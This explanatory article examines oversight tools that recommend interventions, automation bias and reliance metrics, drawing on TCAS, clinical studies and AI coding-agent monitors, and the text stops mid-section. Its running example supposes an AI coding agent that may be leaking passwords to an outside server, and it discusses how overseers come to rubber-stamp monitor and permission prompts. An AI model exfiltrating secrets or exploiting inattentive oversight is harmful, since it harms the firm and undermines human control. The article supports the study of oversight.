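# Oversight tools that recommend interventions, and the risk that overseers defer to them

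## What is an oversight tool that recommends interventions?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. The intervention may be small, such as correcting one output, or large, such as halting a process or retraining the system. Software often helps with the monitoring by raising alarms or sorting suspicious cases to the top of a list. An oversight tool that recommends interventions also proposes a remedy, often with an estimated probability that the remedy is right.

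### An example with three parties

Suppose a firm runs AI coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write, test and deploy software over many steps with little human direction. A monitoring tool reads the log of every session and flags one in which an agent opened a file of passwords and then connected to a server outside the firm. It sends the engineer on duty the message "suspend the agent and revoke its credentials, 85% confident". The agent may be leaking secrets, or it may be copying a backup to a supplier's server, as its task required. If the engineer follows the recommendation and the agent was doing its job, the firm loses hours of work and every other program that uses the same credentials stops, but if she lets a leak continue, outsiders will have the passwords.

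The coding agent is the *overseen system*, the monitoring tool is the *recommender*, and the duty engineer, who has the authority to intervene, is the *overseer*. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish a "task layer", which contains the AI system and the people who work with it, from a surrounding "oversight layer", which contains the overseers, their organisation and, optionally, technology that supports them. In their hospital example, one program looks for bleeding in brain scans, while separate oversight software flags possible misdiagnoses for a senior radiologist. Both programs can be wrong, and an error in one does not necessarily appear in the other.

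The overseer is usually a person, but another AI can fill the role. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well language models supervise agents, a model watches an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the model must either let the agent proceed or replace the action with a different one, and it may intervene only once per run. Interfering with a run that would have succeeded counts against the model, and so does letting the agent make a mistake. The duty engineer can make the same two errors, but she has a recommendation to consider when she decides.

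She also needs the power to refuse it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a message to such a person should contain the outcome at stake, a question she can answer in one line, the available options, a recommendation, and the reason the system cannot decide for itself. A monitor may classify a case as needing a human decision, but the decision should stay with a named owner. That owner must be able to reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the scope or let the work resume. The message in the example is poor by this standard because it gives the engineer a recommendation and a number but no alternatives or reasons.

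### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four successive stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The monitoring tool gathers information when it collects the session logs. It analyses them when it connects the password file with the outside server and classes the pair as a probable leak. It chooses an action when it selects suspension and revocation. The engineer only has to carry the action out. A simpler tool would have stopped after the analysis, with a message such as "possible credential leak", and left her to work out the remedy.

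A recommender therefore sits at the third stage. A ten-step scale associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan describes how much of the choosing the machine does at that stage. The steps below run from least to most automation, and their wording follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard.

| Level | What the system does | The monitoring tool at this level |
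|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The engineer reads the raw logs |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every action open to her |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | "Suspend the agent, or cut its network access" |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | "Suspend the agent and revoke its credentials" |
| 5 | Executes an action once the user approves | The same message, with a button that does it |
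| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto | It suspends the agent in 60 seconds unless she objects |
| 7 | Executes an action, then informs the user | It suspends the agent and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Informs the user afterwards only on request | It suspends the agent; she can look up the record |
| 9 | Informs the user afterwards only if the system decides to | It suspends the agent and reports only some cases |
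| 10 | Acts without human intervention | It suspends agents entirely on its own |

The message in the example is at level 4, or at level 5 if it comes with a button to accept the recommendation. This small difference matters because the button lets an overseer agree with one click, but they still have to investigate to disagree.

The stages and levels combine into what researchers call the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built three versions of one aid that differed in their degree of automation. Their volunteers supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. One version only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the actions needed, which the volunteer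 then had to perform. The most automated version performed the actions too, once the volunteer had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. The last two versions are both recommenders in the sense used here.

The FAA's chapter also limits automation to level 4, suggesting a preferred decision or action, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. A recommender is therefore the most automation a cautious designer would allow for a risky decision, which partly explains why these tools appear in such different trades.

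### Recommenders in use

Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study of cockpit aids for in-flight icing. Ice can build up on the wings or the tailplane, and each requires a different response from the pilot. One aid showed pilots which kind of icing they had. The other also recommended a response, leaving the pilot to compare the advice with the feel of the aircraft.

Clinical decision support software in hospitals uses a patient's record to propose a drug or dose, which the doctor can accept or override. Much medical AI provides analysis without recommending treatment. The scan-reading program in the example from Gaube and colleagues marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, but leaves the treatment to the clinician.

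The tool most similar to the duty engineer's comes from computer security. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft product for teams that monitor company networks. For each incident, it finds similar past incidents, predicts whether the alarm is genuine, and recommends actions to contain the threat. Microsoft has deployed it to hundreds of thousands of organisations. Freitas and Gharib explain that the product recommends actions instead of taking them because full automation would need very high confidence, 99% for instance, to avoid shutting down a critical system by mistake, and tools often cannot reach that.

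In their internal tests, the model's recommended actions were correct 99% of the time (its precision), and it found 62% of the actions that the incidents required (its recall). The precision is already at the level they name, yet an analyst still decides. The test labels came from customers' own analysts, so "correct" means that the model agreed with what an analyst had done, and analysts make mistakes. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) contrasts this kind of guided response with a newer Microsoft agent that runs continuously in the background and looks for malicious activity on its own.

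Approval steps in coding agents fit this category only loosely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. There was no separate recommender, because the agent proposed its own next action. The overseer was the user, who also wanted the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies this double role as a difficulty and describes the "approval fatigue" that sets in when users face one prompt after another and stop paying attention to what they approve.

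Anthropic has since moved most of these decisions up the scale. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure alone cannot show how many users approved them without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that some did. In August 2026, an automated check replaced the prompts by default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is close to the FAA's rule.

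### Terms for what can go wrong

Research on automation divides overseers' mistakes into two kinds. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not report it. For example, an agent leaks passwords, the tool raises no flag, and the engineer never looks at the session. A *commission error* is following the tool's advice when it is wrong, as when the tool recommends suspending an agent that was only copying a backup and the engineer does so. Manzey and colleagues point out that people can make commission errors in different ways. The engineer may never open the log, or she may open it, see the instruction to copy the backup, and trust the tool anyway. Making the log easier to reach would help only in the first case.

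*Over-reliance* means following advice that one should have rejected, as the engineer does when she suspends the backup job. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that one should have followed, as she would if she were tired of false alarms and dismissed the message when the leak was real. The FAA's chapter uses the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same two errors. Gaube and colleagues say the aim is appropriate reliance, which means intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a system that works well.

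Many of these errors come from *automation bias*, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The term describes how a person decides, so an engineer who approves every suspension unread shows automation bias even in a week when every suspension was justified. The FAA's chapter acknowledges that such rules of thumb usually work. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Mitchell and colleagues note that this oversight includes staying alert to automation bias.

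*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities, such as the 85% in the message, and observed frequencies. If the tool is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 recommendations marked "85% confident" prove right. The engineer should still ask what the 85% refers to. A tool could have good grounds for putting the chance of a leak at 85% even when suspending the agent is the wrong response, for example because cutting its network access would stop the leak without breaking anything else. In this message, the 85% is the chance that the recommended intervention is right, which is the probability she needs.

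### Why the overseer's check is in doubt

Organisations buy recommenders because their overseers cannot check everything. Freitas and Gharib start from security teams that have more incidents than they can handle, and the FAA's chapter lists information overload among the reasons for using a decision aid. AI agents add to the volume, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that they produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Yet the overseer's check is also the safeguard against the recommender's own mistakes, so a firm that installs the tool because its engineer has too little time to check still depends on her to catch those mistakes.

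Suppose the tool sends forty recommendations a week, all marked 85%, and is perfectly calibrated. About six will be wrong, and the engineer cannot tell from the score which six. To find them, she has to examine all forty. If she does that thoroughly, the tool has saved her the search for suspicious sessions but little of the work of judging them.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described an early form of this difficulty in industrial plants. She observed that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. The computer decides faster than a person can, and from more variables, so nobody can check each step as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was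 inadequate, it is hard to see on what basis the operator could judge, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

An overseer can usually check a recommendation before acting on it, because a recommender waits for an answer and checking one stated suspicion is usually easier than finding it in the first place. In the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, volunteers could verify most of the aid's diagnoses by opening two to four readings. The duty engineer can open the log and read the agent's instructions. She needs evidence that does not come from the recommender, and enough time to consult it. But checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

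Care with the messages does not help with sessions that the tool fails to flag. Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system stops working properly. In the example, possibly nobody would, because the engineer looks only at the sessions the tool flags.

The engineer can also stop checking and approve every recommendation. In experiments, some pilots and some volunteers at a simulated control-room task have followed wrong advice in this way. Bainbridge thought it pointless to have a computer instruct a person who merely passes the instruction on, because the computer could operate a more reliable device directly. An engineer who approves all forty recommendations takes longer to suspend the same agents that the tool would have suspended by itself, including the six or so that were doing their jobs.

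## When is it right to follow the tool?

A duty engineer who approves all forty recommendations, including the six or so that are wrong, may still have decided well. Suppose she cannot tell from the logs which ones are wrong, and a real leak would harm the firm far more than a needless suspension. Approving all forty is then her best policy, even though it causes about six needless suspensions.

### Grading the decision or the outcome

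Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Many call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this definition. Another ten had people answer before seeing the advice, then measured whether they switched when the advice was correct and kept their own answer when it was wrong. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

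Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which they call "outcome-graded". Two borrowers might submit identical loan applications, and an AI might predict that neither will default. If one of them then defaults, the outcome-graded definition implies that the loan officer was right to follow the AI on one application and wrong to follow it on the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which people rely appropriately if they follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it turns out to be wrong.

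A person who knows only the two track records does best by always following the stronger one. To do better, they need a clue about the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who generally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. The engineer would have such a clue if she knew that the nightly backup often sets off false alarms.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measurement. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own judgement:

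reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own judgement)

Reliance on the AI shows only in cases where the AI and the overseer disagree, because when they agree, following either one leads to the same decision. The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both judgements, and picks the judgement with the higher expected payoff. An overseer who follows the AI more often than this over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

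A person can rely on a tool at the appropriate level and still decide badly. Suppose the engineer and the tool disagree about 20 sessions, and the tool is right about 15 of them and she is right about 5. Someone who could always tell from the logs which was right would side with the tool 15 times, a reliance level of 75%, and get all 20 right. The engineer also sides with the tool 15 times, but the tool is wrong in 4 of those sessions. She therefore gets only 12 sessions right, 11 by siding with the tool and 1 by overruling it, which is fewer than the 15 she would have got by always following the tool.

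Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. They separate it from *reliance loss*, the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. They calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could reach while following the AI as often as the person did. Reliance loss is the gap between that score and the best possible score, and discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the person's actual score. The engineer has no reliance loss, so her whole shortfall of 8 sessions is discrimination loss.

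Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people over-relied on the AI when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than was rational, but found that this lowered their scores only a little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. That loss is probably overestimated, because the ideal decision-maker was fitted to the same answers it was scored on, but a coarser version of the calculation supported the same conclusion. If the conclusion holds more widely, warning people to trust a tool less will do little good unless they also learn to tell its good advice from its bad.

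### How likely must the problem be?

The engineer also has to consider what each action costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent really is leaking passwords, and *L* the harm if nobody intervenes. Let *e* be the share of that harm which the remedy prevents, and *C* the cost of the remedy, which the firm pays whether or not the leak is real. If she does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If she intervenes, it is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Intervening is better when its expected loss is smaller, which simplifies to:

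p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L)

Suppose that suspending one agent does 1 unit of harm (C = 1), that a leak would do 20 units, and that suspension prevents 80% of the leak's harm. The engineer should suspend the agent whenever the chance of a leak exceeds 1/16, or 6.25%. Now suppose that the tool proposes a rollback, which undoes the day's changes to every program that shares the credentials. If the rollback does 10 units of harm and prevents the same share of the leak's harm, she should approve it only if the chance of a leak exceeds 62.5%.

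These thresholds explain why suspending an agent can be a good decision even if most suspensions turn out to be unnecessary. At a 10% chance of a leak, nine in ten suspensions stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. But ten suspensions do 10 units of harm and prevent 16 on average.

The same stated confidence can therefore justify one remedy and rule out another. If "85% confident" is an accurate estimate of the chance that the leak is real, it is far more than enough to justify a suspension and comfortably enough to justify a rollback. It is not enough to justify taking the whole deployment system offline at a cost of 15 units, which would require 93.75%.

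Passing the threshold shows only that a remedy is better than doing nothing. Suppose that cutting the agent's network access loses 0.3 units and prevents 70% of the harm. At a 20% chance of a leak, suspension gains 2.2 units on average and cutting the network gains 2.5. Suspension is better only when the chance of a leak is above 35%. An engineer who receives a single recommendation would not see this comparison unless she made it herself.

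She can also read the log before acting. If the log shows whether there was a leak, she can skip the remedy when there wasn't one, which saves an average of (1 − p) × C. At 85%, that is 0.15 units for a suspension and 1.5 units for a rollback. She has to weigh this saving against her own time and any damage the leak does while she reads. It may well make sense to suspend the agent at once and read the log before rolling anything back.

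### The value judgements inside a recommendation

The arithmetic does not determine *C* or *L*. Someone has to decide how bad a leak would be compared with lost work, and a tool that recommends "suspend" already has an answer built in. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that a recommendation presupposes an aim, a choice of acceptable means, and a way of weighing costs and side effects. Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who values diversity and team spirit and uses software to recommend candidates. She does not know how the software weighs work experience against other qualities. If she follows its ranking, her decision reflects values she never endorsed, even if the software got every fact about the candidates right.

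The engineer could be in the same position. Suppose she knows that the exposed passwords expire tonight, and puts the harm of a leak at 10 units where the tool's designers assumed 20. A rollback would then prevent at most 8 units of harm while causing 10, so she should refuse it even if she were certain of the leak. She accepts the tool's estimate of the probability but not its designers' estimate of the harm. A message that read "roll back, 85% confident" would not show her which of the two estimates she disagreed with.

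These judgements become harder to find when a tool learns from past decisions. Zeiser describes a system that predicts which therapy physicians would choose for a breast-cancer patient, so that users can read the predicted probabilities as recommendations. The probabilities reflect those physicians' views on side effects, which nobody wrote down. The same concern applies to Microsoft's security tool, which Freitas and Gharib scored by its agreement with what analysts had done. An analyst at a bank and one at a small retailer may have judged the harm of an hour's outage very differently.

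Zeiser considers three remedies. Designers can make the tool's values visible, so that users can endorse or reject them. They can let users adjust the values, which for the engineer's firm would mean entering its own figures for *C* and *L*. Or they can limit the tool to describing the situation. Designers of a purely descriptive tool still choose what it measures and which data it learns from, but they leave the user to weigh the costs.

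### When a reviewer improves on the tool

Suppose now that the engineer does read the logs. Does her review produce better decisions than simple obedience would? Take a task with two options, suspending an agent or leaving it running, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. The tool is right in a share *a* of cases. The engineer catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct advice. Together they are right in this share of cases:

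a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

An overseer who sometimes overrides the tool is right more often than the tool alone when (1 − a) × d is greater than a × f. Here *a* is the tool's accuracy, *d* is the share of its wrong recommendations that she corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. If the tool is right 90% of the time, *d* must be more than nine times *f*, because the tool makes nine correct recommendations for every wrong one.

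| Tool's accuracy alone | Review helps only if | With d = 0.5 and f = 0.05 | With d = 0.5 and f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | d > 1.5f | 77% | 74% |
| 75% | d > 3f | 83.8% | 80% |
| 90% | d > 9f | 90.5% | 86% |
| 99% | d > 99f | 94.6% | 89.6% |

When a tool is right 90% of the time, an engineer who corrects half its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct recommendations raises accuracy by half a percentage point. If she wrongly overrides 10%, she lowers it by four points. When the tool is right 99% of the time, even the 5% rate lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points, because in 1,000 cases she corrects 5 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrides about 50 of the 990 correct recommendations. Even if she caught every error, she would have to override less than about 1% of the correct recommendations to improve accuracy.

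The table holds *d* and *f* fixed as the tool improves, but they are unlikely to stay fixed in practice. A better tool's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people may override a tool less as its record improves. Review also helps less on tasks with more than two options, because a reviewer who notices a wrong recommendation can still replace it with another wrong one.

Accuracy also weights all errors equally. In the earlier example, accepting a needless suspension loses 1 unit, while overriding a justified one loses 15. If 90% of the tool's suspension recommendations are justified, review reduces losses only when *d* exceeds 135*f*. For rollbacks, accepting a needless one loses 10 units and overriding a justified one loses 6, so at the same 90% rate *d* needs to exceed only 5.4*f*. The engineer's attention is therefore much more useful for remedies that waste more when they are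 needless.

A reviewer gets a high *d* and a low *f* mainly by having an easy way to check the tool's recommendation. Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that reports whether a maze has a way out. If it answers only "yes", a person must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that the maze has an exit, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none.

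Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five tasks where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. That was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, after the results were known, so the pattern is only suggestive.

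### What experiments on combined decisions have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the duty engineer does.

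People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were too few of them to rule out zero.

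Relative skill mattered more. The combination of people and AI fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI alone outperformed people alone, but beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI. One set of experiments in the sample used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%.

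Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would fit the condition for a useful reviewer. When the AI is 73% accurate on a two-option task, *d* needs to exceed only 2.7*f*, but the people checking hotel reviews did not meet that threshold.

The same team has since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier sample. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have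 grown. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step.

These averages suggest that a firm with a strong recommender is unlikely to gain accuracy by adding a final human review. They do not settle whether the firm should have an overseer. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and that the combination of person and tool should then be compared with people working alone, whom it usually outperforms.

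People can still improve on an AI's judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out. A person deciding whether to accept a tool's advice has to recognise which of them is wrong in a particular case, but combining their judgements can improve accuracy without that step.

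### A tool that pilots must obey

In aviation, the rule is for pilots to follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet TCAS issues a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that point. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, a command such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds, without first consulting air traffic control.

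On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich was working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot said that TCAS indicated a climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the Boeing was ahead to the right, when it was coming from the left. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

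The Tupolev's crew had not ignored their training, since their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator, by contrast, had based its training on clear instructions to follow TCAS. The international rules were also inconsistent. Training objectives circulated in 1997 by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, already required pilots to follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction (ICAO, 2022), but another ICAO document left pilots free to use their best judgement in resolving a traffic conflict.

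*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, argues that pilots must follow commands from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, mainly because a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The system issues a command only when the controller's separation of the aircraft has failed or is not working well enough, and stopping to clarify the situation could use up the time needed to escape. The BFU objected to a German regulation that called the commands "recommendations", because it thought pilots should have only one possible response.

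The case for following the tool is even stronger when its recommendations are coordinated. The Tupolev's descent made the Boeing's correct command dangerous, whereas the engineer can reject one recommendation without making the tool's others worse. TCAS can reverse its commands during an encounter, but the conditions for a reversal were never met as the two aircraft descended together.

In October 2002, the BFU called on ICAO to require pilots to obey TCAS commands. The current British rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO ranks stall and ground-proximity warnings above TCAS commands. It also cautions that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the command. Pilots may therefore refuse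 a command because of a danger that TCAS does not assess, but they are not supposed to refuse based on their own assessment of the other aircraft.

Many pilots still do not follow TCAS commands. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of commands as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance had improved markedly 12 seconds after the command, but pilots were still flying almost a third of commands incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol acknowledged that the study could not directly determine the effect on safety. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes a function that links TCAS to the autopilot as one way to improve the response. This is close to Bainbridge's point that a person who only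 passes on a computer's instruction adds little.

Unlike the pilot, the duty engineer can open a log that may contain evidence the tool missed, and she usually has minutes to read it. For a reversible step that causes little disruption, such as a suspension, her firm could still reasonably adopt the pilots' rule and have her act first and check afterwards. She should check before approving a rollback, because it is more disruptive and there is enough time to check.

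## How often do people follow wrong recommendations?

Whether a review improves on the tool depends partly on *d*, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Psychologists began to measure this in the 1990s with students using a simple flight simulator, and medical researchers now run similar experiments with doctors and AI. Their figures for how often people follow wrong advice range from 7% to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

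### Students and pilots in simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the method. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button each of the 100 times the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

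The aid did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the map or the gauges showed that each one was wrong. Only one student rejected all six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

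The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a system that carried out its instructions automatically would have scored almost as well as the students who used it. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

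Skitka's group then ran a similar task with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither adding a copilot who had to watch the same instruments nor telling students that they must verify every instruction made a detectable difference. Students whose training described omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors than students with ordinary training (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84), but they missed as many unannounced events.

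Undergraduates have little at stake in a simulated flight, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also studied professional airline pilots in a more realistic NASA simulator, and published the results in 1998. The pilots missed more than half of the automation failures that triggered no alarm. When a warning indicated an engine fire but the other engine instruments looked normal, every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a warning would not be enough on its own to justify a shutdown. About two-thirds later remembered corroborating signs that had not been there.

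Shutting down one engine usually does far less harm than ignoring a real fire, so obeying the warning may have been a sensible policy. The false memories are more troubling for oversight, because an overseer who wrongly remembers checking will sincerely say that she checked, and her employer will have no reason to doubt her.

### The role of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey give the most influential explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that both kinds of error come largely from where people direct their attention. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, so when a tool is usually right, they check the underlying data less often. Their checks seldom find errors, and skipping a check seldom has visible consequences, so they check even less. If they notice a failure, they become more careful again, at least for a time.

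The duty engineer could easily develop this habit. If she suspends a coding agent without opening the log, and the agent was only copying a backup, she may never find out that the suspension was unnecessary. If she doesn't, she will count it as another time the tool was right.

Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who look at the decisive reading without taking it in, because they expect it to agree with the tool. They found evidence of these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them.

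The joystick task fits this account well, since it competed with the gauges for the students' attention. But people in medical experiments often have nothing to do but judge one case at a time, and they still make such errors, so competition between tasks doesn't seem to be the whole cause.

### Physicians with flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

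Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. The headline figure of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) is the gap estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for other sources of variation in the scores.

Both numbers are average scores, not the share of wrong recommendations that physicians followed. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the score gave credit for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against them, and for sensible next steps. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis could still earn some of those points. The averages also appear to include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was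 about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the gap may have been even wider among physicians who read the flawed advice. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

An experiment on mammograms gives a more direct measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the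 right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The researchers staged the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong. A real product might have a different error rate or make different kinds of mistakes.

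### Overturned judgements and time pressure

If researchers record a person's own judgement first, they can see whether advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates beside the images. The AI was a working program, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

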